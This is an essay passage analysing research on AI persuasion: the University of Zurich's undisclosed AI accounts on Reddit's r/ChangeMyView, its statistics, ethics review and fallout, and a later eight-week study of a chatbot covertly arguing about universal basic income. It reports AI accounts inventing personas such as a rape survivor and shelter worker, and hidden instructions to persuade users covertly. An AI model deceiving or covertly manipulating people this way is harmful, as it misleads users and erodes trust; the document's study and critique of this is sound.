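The Decoder reports different totals from the abstract, with 1,783 comments earning 137 deltas over roughly four months. That is a rate of 7.7%, less than half the rate for Personalization or Generic. All three conditions had higher rates, the lowest being 9.0% for Community Aligned, so the totals must include comments that the researchers left out of their analysis and that earned deltas less often than the ones they kept. If about 70 of the deltas came from the 478 analyzed posts, the other 1,305 comments earned about 67, a rate of 5.1%.

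Deleted posts could explain part of the mismatch between the totals and the published rates. If the 583 comments on those posts earned no deltas, the remaining 722 would have a delta rate of about 9.3%, close to the Community Aligned figure, and both could be correct. But other explanations could also fit the numbers, and nobody has published the number of deltas on deleted posts.

The source of those 722 additional comments is less clear. The archive contains hardly more comments than discussions, so they can't mostly be follow-up replies in the same discussions. It also has 1,515 discussions, over 450 more than the 1,061 posts in the abstract. The researchers described the experiment as still ongoing when they wrote the abstract, so some of the extra comments may have been posted later. Others may come from an earlier phase with a different design. The archive also covers five Reddit forums,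 so at least a few comments appeared outside r/ChangeMyView.

The archive doesn't settle the matter, because it has about 250 fewer comments than The Decoder's total and lacks the condition labels needed to recalculate the three rates. Jaidka and Ahmed mention publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account, but these can't apply to all 33 accounts in their data, which would then have at least 198 deltas in total. The reported totals could apply to the 13 accounts that were still active when the moderators published their list.

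The 7.7% figure combines all the conditions, so it can't show whether personal data helped. It isn't a corrected version of the 18.0% and 16.8% figures, and it can't be compared directly with the human baseline of 2.7%, which the researchers calculated by different rules.

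## What the undisclosed AI accounts wrote

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the Zurich accounts' comments. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) lists some of the subjects, including whether owners are to blame for aggressive pit bulls, whether diversity programs were bound to fail and whether browsing Reddit is a waste of time. The magazine's reporter read dozens of the comments and thought "most of them seemed reasonable and genuine enough".

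Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each of the 1,532 comments in the archive separately for use of identity, rhetoric and cues to biased reasoning.

### The labels and how the researchers checked them

The label "identity targeting" meant that the writer referred to a characteristic of the person addressed, such as race, religion, politics, age or job. The label "identity adoption" meant that the writer claimed such a characteristic in the first person, for example by saying "as a lawyer".

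The model's labels for rhetoric covered agreement (including partial agreement and concessions), disagreement (including corrections and challenges to a premise) and six kinds of authority. The researchers adapted these categories from a scheme for analyzing discussions between Wikipedia editors. A comment could receive several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | Share of comments |
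|---|---|
| Identity targeting | 46.1% |
| Identity adoption | 42.9% |
| Either of these | 67.2% |
| Agreement | 72.6% |
| Disagreement | 93.3% |
| Authority: external sources, such as laws and studies | 74.8% |
| Authority: personal experience | 64.7% |
| Authority: what people generally believe or expect | 15.5% |
| Authority: position in an institution | 6.5% |
| Authority: training or credentials | 3.9% |
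| Authority: the forum's own rules | 0.1% |

The third set of labels covered eight mental shortcuts described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The most common, found in 43.8% of comments, was the availability heuristic, which means treating a vivid example as evidence that something happens often. The next most common were judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype or story (40.5%) and answering an easier question than the one at issue (40.4%).

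Jaidka and Ahmed checked some labels much more carefully than others. They reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases for identity and found no systematic errors. They report no check of the agreement and authority labels on these comments, relying instead on an earlier study, coauthored by Jaidka, that used the same scheme. For biased reasoning, two people judged 400 of the model's labels, and the researchers rewrote the model's instructions in response. The model's new labels for the same 400 cases matched one person's judgments 94.7% of the time and the other's 96.0%. The researchers acknowledge that the model would probably do less well on new cases, since they had used these ones to improve the instructions.

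The bias labels describe the reasoning in a comment, not its effect on readers. Jaidka and Ahmed give no comparable figures for human commenters, who presumably also argue from vivid examples. Their abstract lists confirmation bias among the most common cues, but it ranks fifth of the eight in their counts, at 24.4%.

### "Targeting" is not tailoring

The label behind the 46.1% figure covers much more than tailoring to the OP. In Jaidka and Ahmed's printed examples, the model marked "teenagers" in a comment about mental health diagnoses, "American tourists" in one about relations with Europe, and "Abrahamic faiths" in one about religion. In another comment it marked "these people" and "you". A model given no information about the OP could have written any of these phrases, because the subject of the post calls for them.

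The label can also miss real tailoring. A model told that the OP is a young conservative might choose an argument about taxes over one about fairness without mentioning age or politics. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, personal data made no visible difference to GPT-4's writing.

The archive doesn't label which comments were written with a profile of the original poster, so outsiders can't compare them with comments written without one. Jaidka and Ahmed's figures therefore can't show what personalization changed.

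### The invented speakers

The Decoder reports that one account, arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen how setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* includes that comment and one in which an account posing as a Black man criticized the Black Lives Matter movement.

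Some of the accounts invented detailed personal histories. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a comment by a fictional centrist about a fictional Hispanic wife and her family. It describes her parents' move from El Salvador, her father's amnesty in 1993 and the family's voting record to support the claim that nearly all her relatives favor strict immigration control. Other personas on the CMV Mod Team's list include a trauma counselor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

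Willison quotes a planned prompt that forbade lying about "facts and real events" but told the model it was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". In practice, invented experiences are hard to separate from false claims about facts. What the shelter worker had seen and what the in-laws believed served as evidence about the world, and readers had no way of knowing that both were invented.

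At least a fifth of the comments in the archive also described personal experience without claiming a particular identity. The model labeled 991 comments as appealing to experience but only 657 as claiming an identity. Any of these experiences presented as the writer's own must also have been false, since a language model has no job, family or past.

### Fitting the reader and inventing the speaker

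Reports on the experiment often treat the AI accounts' invented personas as personalization. The moderators objected to the profiling of original posters, then listed the personas as examples of what the AI had done and called such comments "personalized". The Atlantic described the fake backstories, then credited the accounts' success to arguments tailored to each original poster, without mentioning that the generic comments had done almost as well.

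Tailoring an argument to a reader requires facts about that person, but the post alone is enough to invent a speaker to make the argument. If someone writes that paid surrogacy should be illegal, a former surrogate is a good witness against that view, whatever the poster's age, politics or location. The same invented witness could also persuade everyone else in the discussion.

This might persuade people because a first-person account sounds like direct knowledge, and nobody on a pseudonymous forum can check it. It is also awkward to tell someone they are wrong about their own life. Some personas took the side readers would least expect, like the immigrant family in favor of strict border control, and people may trust a speaker more if they seem to have no stake in the conclusion. The Zurich experiment did not test any of these explanations.

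A model that inferred that the OP was a veteran could pretend to be one too, so some of the invented speakers may have been tailored to their readers. But The Decoder was probably wrong to link the personas to the Personalization condition alone. If each of the three conditions produced about a third of the archive, Personalization accounts for about 511 comments. Even if every one of those claimed an identity and appealed to personal experience, at least 146 claimed identities and 480 appeals to experience came from the other two conditions. If Personalization produced as much as half of the archive, the other conditions would still account for more than 200 appeals to experience.

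The fine-tuned model in the Community Aligned condition is one likely source of the invented personal details. People on the forum often argue from their own lives, and a model that imitates them will write as if it had a job or children, even without instructions to invent a persona.

Separating the effect of profiling the reader from the effect of inventing a speaker would take an experiment with four groups, in which the model has a profile of the reader, permission to invent a speaker, both, or neither. The three Zurich conditions varied the profile but, as far as the abstract shows, not the permission to invent.

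### Were the accounts unlike human commenters?

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts "inverted the typical distribution on every dimension" compared with human commenters. The accounts disagreed more, appealed to authority more and relied more on outside sources. The figures for human commenters come from two earlier studies, neither of which is a good match. Jaidka and Ahmed did not label any human comments from the same discussions, but they call doing so a priority for future work.

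The claim about disagreement is the weakest. Disagreement appeared in 93.3% of the comments, but this mostly shows that the accounts followed the forum's rule on direct replies. At least 65.9% of the comments contained both agreement and disagreement, which suggests that the models often conceded one point before disputing another. Freeborn and colleagues had linked this pattern to deltas.

Human commenters on the forum also disagree most of the time. *Incivility and Rigidity* (Churina and Jaidka, 2024) scored agreement and disagreement in political arguments from 0 to 12, and its baseline for r/ChangeMyView averaged 7.86 for disagreement and 2.08 for agreement. Jaidka and Ahmed state that people there agree and disagree about equally often, but that claim comes from *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024), which searched human counterarguments for stock phrases from the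 Wikipedia scheme and found 12 that signaled agreement and 12 that signaled disagreement. These counts of matching phrases don't show what share of comments agreed or disagreed.

*AI Argues Differently* (2025), however, compared counterarguments by humans and three language models on r/ChangeMyView and found that the models' counterarguments were more explicitly respectful, more positive, and closer in style to the original post. These differences were consistent enough for a simple program to be highly effective at telling AI comments from human ones. The Zurich comments came from different models, and their prompts may have made them more combative, but the archive contains no evidence that they were more hostile than human comments.

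The difference in outside sources is more believable. Of 89 arguments in Churina and Jaidka's baseline, 67 appealed to no authority, 19 to personal experience and 2 to an external source. The gap from 74.8% is too large for the small sample alone to explain. But the authority counts in that study are not reliable. One table lists 2 external references for the model fine-tuned on Reddit and another lists 11, so some columns seem to have been mixed up.

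The label for external sources is also broad, because a comment can get it just by mentioning a law. Jaidka and Ahmed did not check whether the studies and reports the accounts mentioned were real or were described accurately. A high citation rate could therefore mean well-supported arguments, invented evidence or both.

### Did the invented stories win deltas?

Jaidka and Ahmed did not match their labels to the deltas that individual comments received. They found that 64.7% of comments appealed to personal experience, which shows what the models tended to write, but those appeals could have made the comments more persuasive, less persuasive or neither.

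The best indirect evidence comes from people's comments on the same forum. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, trained a program to recognize stories and applied it to 963,253 comments from between 2013 and 2015, before language models could have written them. Comments containing a story had 86% higher odds of earning a delta, after the researchers adjusted for length and for differences between individual commenters and OPs. On a continuous scale of how story-like a comment was, the odds rose by 57% for each standard deviation. Whether a story made readers curious mattered most, while clear characters and a clear order of events added little. Two earlier studies of the forum had found weaker links or none. Nabhani and colleagues think this is partly because those studies sorted comments simply into stories and non-stories.

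This correlation may not hold for invented stories. Someone who has worked in a shelter probably also knows more about the subject, and that knowledge, rather than the story, could earn the delta. Inventing a shelter worker gives a model a story but no added knowledge. Prompts to tell stories did not help in the Levers experiments, but those were conversations about British politics, and a story may be more persuasive in a single comment by someone who appears to be human.

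## Consent, ethics review and the response to the Reddit experiment

The Zurich researchers submitted their plan to an ethics committee in April 2024, about seven months before the first AI comments appeared on r/ChangeMyView. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussions about values, and the only one to use AI bots. None of the forum's users agreed to take part, and much of the later dispute was about whether anything could justify experimenting on them without their consent.

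### From the ethics review to the decision not to publish

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the study "exceptionally challenging". Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum about the experiment until they had finished collecting data, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The committee's opinions are not legally binding, so it could not have stopped them.

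When the researchers later contacted the moderators, they said the study had been approved and quoted an approval number. But the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on people's values. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments during the experiment without consulting the committee, so the profiling of posters began without any ethics review.

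The researchers had pointed the moderators to a provision for group applications, which lets applicants leave the details of individual studies open. The moderators warned that this provision invited abuse. It remains in the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), the ethics committee's guide for applicants. A group application can cover several studies over up to four years. Researchers have to apply again only if a change of plan changes an answer on the committee's checklist from "no" to "yes", and they are responsible for checking this themselves.

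In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done, apologized for breaking the rule on AI and asked to inform the forum's members. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed "rather surprised" by the negative reaction. The moderators asked them to apologize to users and not to publish, and filed an ethics complaint with the university. The ethics committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but the committee had no authority to block publication. The university considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance.

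The moderators made the experiment public on Saturday, April 26. On Monday, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers. By Tuesday the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later offered users a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who opposed the experiment, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

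The university also disputed that the experiment was its own. It told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation because she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

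The university promised an internal investigation and a stricter review process that would involve online communities before experiments began. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have disclosed the outcome of the investigation or the legal demands. The September 2025 guide doesn't mention online communities, although the committee may be consulting them anyway.

### The researchers' defense

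The researchers argued that they needed "an unaware setting" to study AI accounts that nobody recognizes as AI, because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. In posts quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they added that earlier research had taken place in "highly artificial environments", often with paid participants. Most of the experiments covered so far fit that description.

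The researchers also chose a forum where people ask to be contradicted, so the accounts argued only with people who had invited it. A team member checked every comment for harmful content. The researchers considered the volume of comments negligible. Reddit had hidden the posts of most of their accounts within two weeks, and the remaining 13 posted 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 posts a day on the whole forum.

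Malicious actors can already run the same operation, and they won't submit it for ethics review or tell users afterwards. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers said their work could help communities protect themselves against such people. If hidden AI accounts really are several times as persuasive as ordinary users, forums and regulators need to know, and without experiments like this one, people who want to exploit that may find out first.

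### What the critics objected to

People on r/ChangeMyView invite arguments from other people, under rules that forbid undisclosed AI, but they had not agreed to have their ethnicity and politics guessed from their posting history. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that research of high social value can justify deception, but that informed consent is a cornerstone of research ethics because it "underpins respect for persons". Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had consented.

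Although the researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, one accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of innocent deaths, and another argued that the 9/11 "controlled demolition" theory had some merit. In a third, the AI posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. The people who checked the comments either missed these or thought them acceptable.

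In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that having an AI pose as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admits that she might not have foreseen this problem if she had been on an ethics committee. That is a good reason to require a new review when a study's method changes.

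It is hard to tell how much harm the experiment did to individuals. Most people who received an AI comment got only one, and many of the arguments were ordinary. The effect could be much worse for someone who had survived a rape and opened up to a fake survivor. The university had called the risks minimal, but nobody seems to have asked the original posters. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, pointed to the reactions on the forum as evidence that the experiment had caused harm. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, said it made him feel violated, though he thought the researchers meant well.

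Critics were at least as worried about the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked, in comments to Retraction Watch, whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. This is a serious concern because personal stories carry weight there, and a reader who suspects that a commenter who claims to be a former surrogate mother is a bot has little reason to listen to her. Some of that trust was already misplaced, since other people could have been running hidden bots too. But the forum had some protection. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the Zurich accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

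In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argues that the experiment also wronged the marginalized groups that the accounts impersonated, by misrepresenting them. Other researchers may suffer too, because companies cite such scandals when they restrict access to their platforms, even though the companies experiment on their own users. The Coalition wants laws that require companies as well as scientists to be open about experiments on the public.

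### Did the experiment have to be secret?

Hurst would allow research without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers would also have to tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes similar American rules. A review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and participants get further information afterwards where appropriate. These rules don't bind Zurich, but they show that necessity alone isn't enough to justify a waiver.

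The researchers' claim that secrecy was necessary was strongest for the comparison between AI and human commenters. If forum members had known that AI accounts were commenting, they might have grown suspicious of well-written comments by strangers, and the AI's success rate would have been weak evidence of how persuasive undisclosed bots are.

The argument is weaker for the effect of personal data, because that comparison was between two sets of AI comments. If the moderators had announced that some accounts would be AI for the next few months, without naming them, and had let people opt out, trust in both sets would probably have fallen by a similar amount. The comparison would have remained fairly sound, although people on their guard might have been especially wary of a comment that suited them unusually well.

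An intrusive experiment should also be able to answer its question, and this one was far too small to detect a modest benefit from personalization. Dominique Sprumont, head of the canton of Vaud's research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". That is too harsh on the experiment as a whole, which produced useful evidence that AI comments can earn deltas at a high rate. But the researchers could have worked out beforehand that profiling people was unlikely to teach them much with the number of posts they were collecting.

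### Other ways to run the test

The moderators cited OpenAI as an example of how to do this research ethically. The company had its models write replies to existing r/ChangeMyView posts without publishing them, and human raters judged how persuasive these were compared with replies people had written. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that a reply from one of its better models had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a human one. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories of risk tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities.

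This test avoided deceiving anyone, but it couldn't replace the Zurich experiment. The raters were not the people the replies were meant to persuade, and a reply can impress a bystander without persuading the person it answers. The moderators were therefore wrong to suggest that the Zurich experiment showed "nothing new". However, an offline test would have been a good, inexpensive way to check whether personalized drafts looked better than generic ones before trying them on anyone.

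Researchers can also get consent without revealing exactly what a study is about. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, describe experiments in which researchers tell people that a study is about news consumption in general and explain the real purpose at the end. Participants know that they are in a study and agree to the use of their data, but they don't know what to watch out for. Participants in the eight-week study described in the next section also gave consent, but the persuasion was covert. This approach reduces the problem the Zurich researchers complained about but doesn't remove it, because people in a study may still be more alert than people on a forum.

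Studies with consenting participants have already shown that AI can change people's minds. In one described by The Atlantic, people who believed in conspiracy theories volunteered to talk to an AI, and about a quarter gave up their belief after three exchanges. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told the magazine that the Zurich finding fitted what laboratory experiments had shown. This agreement makes the finding more believable, but it also means the covert experiment added less than its researchers claimed.

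The researchers could also have asked the moderators first, which Hurst compares to asking a school's administration before doing research in the school. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them in advance, and they have a list of studies in which the forum has taken part. But they would have refused this one, because it manipulated members rather than observing them. A rule requiring their permission would therefore have prevented any covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView.

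A refusal would have been a real loss to research, but the possibility of refusal is why permission matters. A commenter on Retraction Watch suggested that the researchers could have asked members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, or opened their own forum with more permissive rules. The commenter expected few people to join such a forum, and saw this as a sign that the researchers were exploiting other people's work in building a community.

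Sen and colleagues propose a more general framework for "social challenge studies", their term for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a risk, such as deception or loss of privacy, in order to learn from it. The name comes from medical challenge studies, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines and drugs. Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, these volunteers know what is being done to them and have agreed to it.

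When participants cannot protect themselves during a study, Sen and colleagues want researchers to meet these conditions:

- justify the deception to an oversight board;
- show that no less harmful method would do;
- limit how much people see, how often and how upsetting it is;
- prepare a thorough debriefing, and let people withdraw their data where possible;
- get approval from the platform or moderators if individual consent is impossible;
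- be open about the methods and their limits.

The Zurich researchers partly met a few of these conditions. They submitted a plan to an ethics board, though it differed from the one they carried out, and they rarely commented more than once in a discussion. They disclosed the experiment only after it was over, and they never had the moderators' approval.

The second condition may rule out fewer studies than it seems to. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that some alternative nearly always exists, so they ask whether it would be equally valid, realistic and large in scale. A covert field experiment can usually meet this condition because no alternative is as realistic. The requirement to get the community's approval is therefore the most likely to stop such a study.

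Researchers need to look for harm even when participants consent. Sen and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Clifford and Sullivan (2023) in which asking people about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions also offered an alternative explanation. Clifford and Sullivan could measure this because they followed the same people for weeks, whereas the Zurich researchers did not follow up with anyone.

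(The summary of the Zurich experiment by Sen and colleagues is unreliable. They say it lasted a month and covered 404 discussions, and both figures are far too low. They also write that legal action followed, while reports from the time mention only Reddit's demands.)

### Two other experiments without consent

Several scholars compared the Reddit experiment with one that Facebook ran for a week in 2012. The company changed how many positive or negative posts people saw in their News Feed to test whether this affected what they wrote, and found a slight effect. The experiment involved more than 689,000 users and caused an uproar when the results came out in 2014. Its defenders argued that it complied with Facebook's data policy, but few people would take accepting a website's terms as agreement to a psychological experiment. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the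 wrong way.

Fiesler considers the Reddit experiment far worse than the Facebook study, and Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech called it the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen, "no contest". The Facebook study involved hundreds of times more people, but it only rearranged posts that users' friends had written. The Zurich researchers deceived individual users about who was speaking to them, sometimes after profiling them, and broke r/ChangeMyView's rules. Alpert and Adams also consider the Reddit experiment worse, because the manipulation was more personal and more political.

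A second, more recent comparison is *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave Reddit users symbolic awards worth $1 to see whether these made them more active. The study ran from April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public, to January 2026. Some awards came from an account that called itself a bot and others from one that looked human. The accompanying message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or said the post had won a lottery.

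The ethics committee at the London School of Economics approved the design, but none of the users in the experiment consented. The "human" account was automated too, and the researchers assigned the compliments at random, regardless of what each user had written. They nevertheless took much more care than the Zurich researchers to avoid harm. They excluded forums about politics, mental health and self-help, then filtered the remaining posts for sensitive topics, first with a word list and then with GPT-4. They considered adding AI-written public comments but decided against it because the comments were generic and might have annoyed people.

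The awards did not make users more active. Awards from the bot with the lottery message seemed to make people post a little less over the next 12 hours, although with so many comparisons this could be chance. The researchers decided not to enlarge the sample because it would be ethically problematic to keep experimenting on people without consent when the awards didn't seem to benefit them.

The experiment's weakest point is the debriefing. The researchers consider private messages pointless because people won't remember the award, so they plan a single public post when the study is published, which most recipients will probably never see. They also don't mention asking the moderators of the 12 forums they used. By Hurst's standards, the experiment passes easily on risk but falls short on community permission and on telling people afterwards. However, an unexpected compliment imposes far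 less on people than a false account of rape, and it makes sense to demand less when so little can go wrong.

### Whether to publish the results

The moderators argued that publication would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments, and that researchers who violate a community should have something to lose. This is a good argument for deterring academics, since publications are much of what they work for. But blocking publication would not deter the malicious actors whom the experiment was meant to help people resist.

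Under the University of Zurich's current guide, researchers who use deception must explain it to participants immediately after collecting the data, and those who collect data covertly must get participants' written consent before using it. The guide is dated after the experiment, so the rules may have been different at the time. But the researchers knew every original poster's username and could have asked each of them for permission to use their data. Many would not have answered, and those who did might have been unusually sympathetic, which would have made the results less reliable.

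The decision not to publish came after the abstract had circulated and newspapers had reported its main claims. It left the public unable to check those claims against fuller figures, such as each condition's deltas on deleted posts. The Atlantic called it "its own sort of shame" that probably nobody would ever be able to assess the result fully.

The researchers could have released the totals for each condition, or let an independent statistician check them, without publishing the journal article. The moderators would probably have objected to that too, since they thought even a well-designed study conducted this way would be unethical. But the totals would not have identified any user, and people are still quoting the percentages.

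## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion in American voters who had agreed to take part in an experiment. The participants used a chatbot during the summer of 2026, after being warned that they might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on one policy without revealing that this was its aim. Their opinions barely changed, while a single overtly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect.

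### The chatbot and its hidden instruction

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), under which the government would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they worked. To find participants, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand completed the first survey and enrolled. Of the 3,160 people in the main experiment, about half were Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in those states.

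The researchers built their own chat service, with features such as web search and voice conversations, so that people could use it for everyday tasks. It ran DeepSeek V3.2 by default, but participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

After about four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They added a hidden instruction to the chatbot for 1,422 people and left it unmodified for another 1,106. The remaining 632 also kept the unmodified chatbot, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey. The second group had a neutral chat at that point instead.

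The hidden instruction made the model argue for or against UBI, whichever opposed the participant's own view. For the 99 neutral participants in this group, the model's side was random. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, the model had to mention UBI as a relevant idea and add a sentence or two for its side. It could do so only once per conversation, and not at all if there was no natural opening.

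The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of this group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject. Fewer than half (44%) had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and people across the whole group averaged 1.2 such conversations in eight weeks. These figures were low even though, midway through, the researchers began showing all three groups news stories and suggested questions that created openings for UBI.

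The researchers measured opinions by averaging answers to three questions about a guaranteed income, one of which proposed $1,500 a month for every adult. They scored shifts toward the chatbot's side as positive. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the results.

### A tenfold gap

| | Shift toward the argued side (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
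|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| One overt conversation | 0.358 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

On a single policy question with the answers reduced to two categories, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. Velez and colleagues got P = 0.025 with a one-sided test, which tests only for movement toward the chatbot's side. That choice was preregistered and makes sense here, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. The experiment is more informative about how large the effect could be, since even the top of the interval is only about a fifth of the overt effect.

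The gap can't be due to the models being unpersuasive, because in an earlier test with 1,000 online workers, one conversation about universal basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

This is partly because many people never received a covert argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received a covert argument because of the instruction, assuming that the instruction could change opinions only through these conversations. The lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. People who received any covert arguments had an average of 2.7 conversations containing them, so their exposure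 generally went beyond a single passing remark.

The researchers also checked whether people who received more covert persuasion moved further. They ran the hidden instruction on participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would argue about UBI with each person. The third with the highest predictions later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further. This is only weak evidence that additional persuasion had no effect. If every conversation had the same small effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too imprecise to detect that.

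Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who in the previous 24 hours had written something that gave the chatbot a chance to argue, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the average. That analysis came after the fact and compares people selected by their own behavior, but it suggests that the arguments' effect faded.

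Overt persuasion also fades. In the Levers study, about two fifths of the effect remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that 57% remained after five weeks. If the effect of the overt conversation about UBI faded at similar rates, it would have been four to six times the covert effect after about a month, rather than ten times. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

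Weaker arguments probably explain much of what is left. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The researchers think a brief aside in a conversation about something else can't persuade as much as a sustained, information-heavy exchange. This is plausible and fits the Levers study's findings on factual claims, but it is untested because no group in the experiment received longer or more forceful covert arguments.

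There is little sign that people steered away from the subject. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and had just as many conversations that gave the chatbot an opening, around 18 per person. Only 11% of the covert group's openings led to a mention of UBI, so it was mostly the chatbot that held back. However, people had to hold ten conversations a week to get paid, which may have kept users who would otherwise have left.

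The covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more openly would risk losing more users. To explore this, the researchers took opening messages from covert conversations, generated replies under the overt instruction, and scored both versions using a model trained to predict people's preferences. The covert replies scored higher in 67% of pairs. This is evidence about which replies people would prefer, but it doesn't measure whether the replies would change their minds.

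### The social-media pilot

A pilot in late July had a different result. The researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two versions of the chatbot for about a week. When a participant brought up social media, one version argued that it was good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. In a survey during that week, people with the one-sided version were 0.17 standard deviations more favorable to social media than people with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the end of September, when it was no longer significant.

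The social media pilot's initial effect was five times as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments about UBI. The pilot used a much more forceful instruction, which required the model to make a full case for the benefits, volunteer no harms, bring objections back to the benefits and guide web searches toward favorable evidence. Participants had also raised the subject themselves. However, the pilot was not preregistered, and its balanced version described harms as well as benefits. Some of the difference may therefore come from people becoming more worried about social media after using the balanced version.

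The pilot suggests that the tiny effect on views about UBI applies to a very discreet chatbot, not to every kind of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept their instruction restrained, and that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive as well as change its instructions. But they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, because opinions on UBI should be fairly easy to change.

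### The part played by personal data

The experiment does not estimate the effect of personalization. The hidden instruction depended on one personal fact, the participant's prior opinion, which determined only which side the chatbot argued. Chatbots arguing the same side got the same instruction, whatever the participants' age, politics or reasons for their opinion. The experiment also had no group whose chatbot argued without regard to prior opinions.

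Even with such a group, the comparison would have been hard to interpret, because a chatbot that argued for UBI with everyone would often be arguing with people who already agreed. Knowing people's opinions would help it avoid this without making its arguments any better.

The chatbot may have had other personal data. Participants could upload a "handoff document" containing preferences and conversation histories from another AI service, and the software added it to the model's instructions. The model could have used this when arguing about UBI, although this wasn't part of the hidden instruction. People in all three groups could upload these documents, so comparing the groups doesn't show what effect the documents had.

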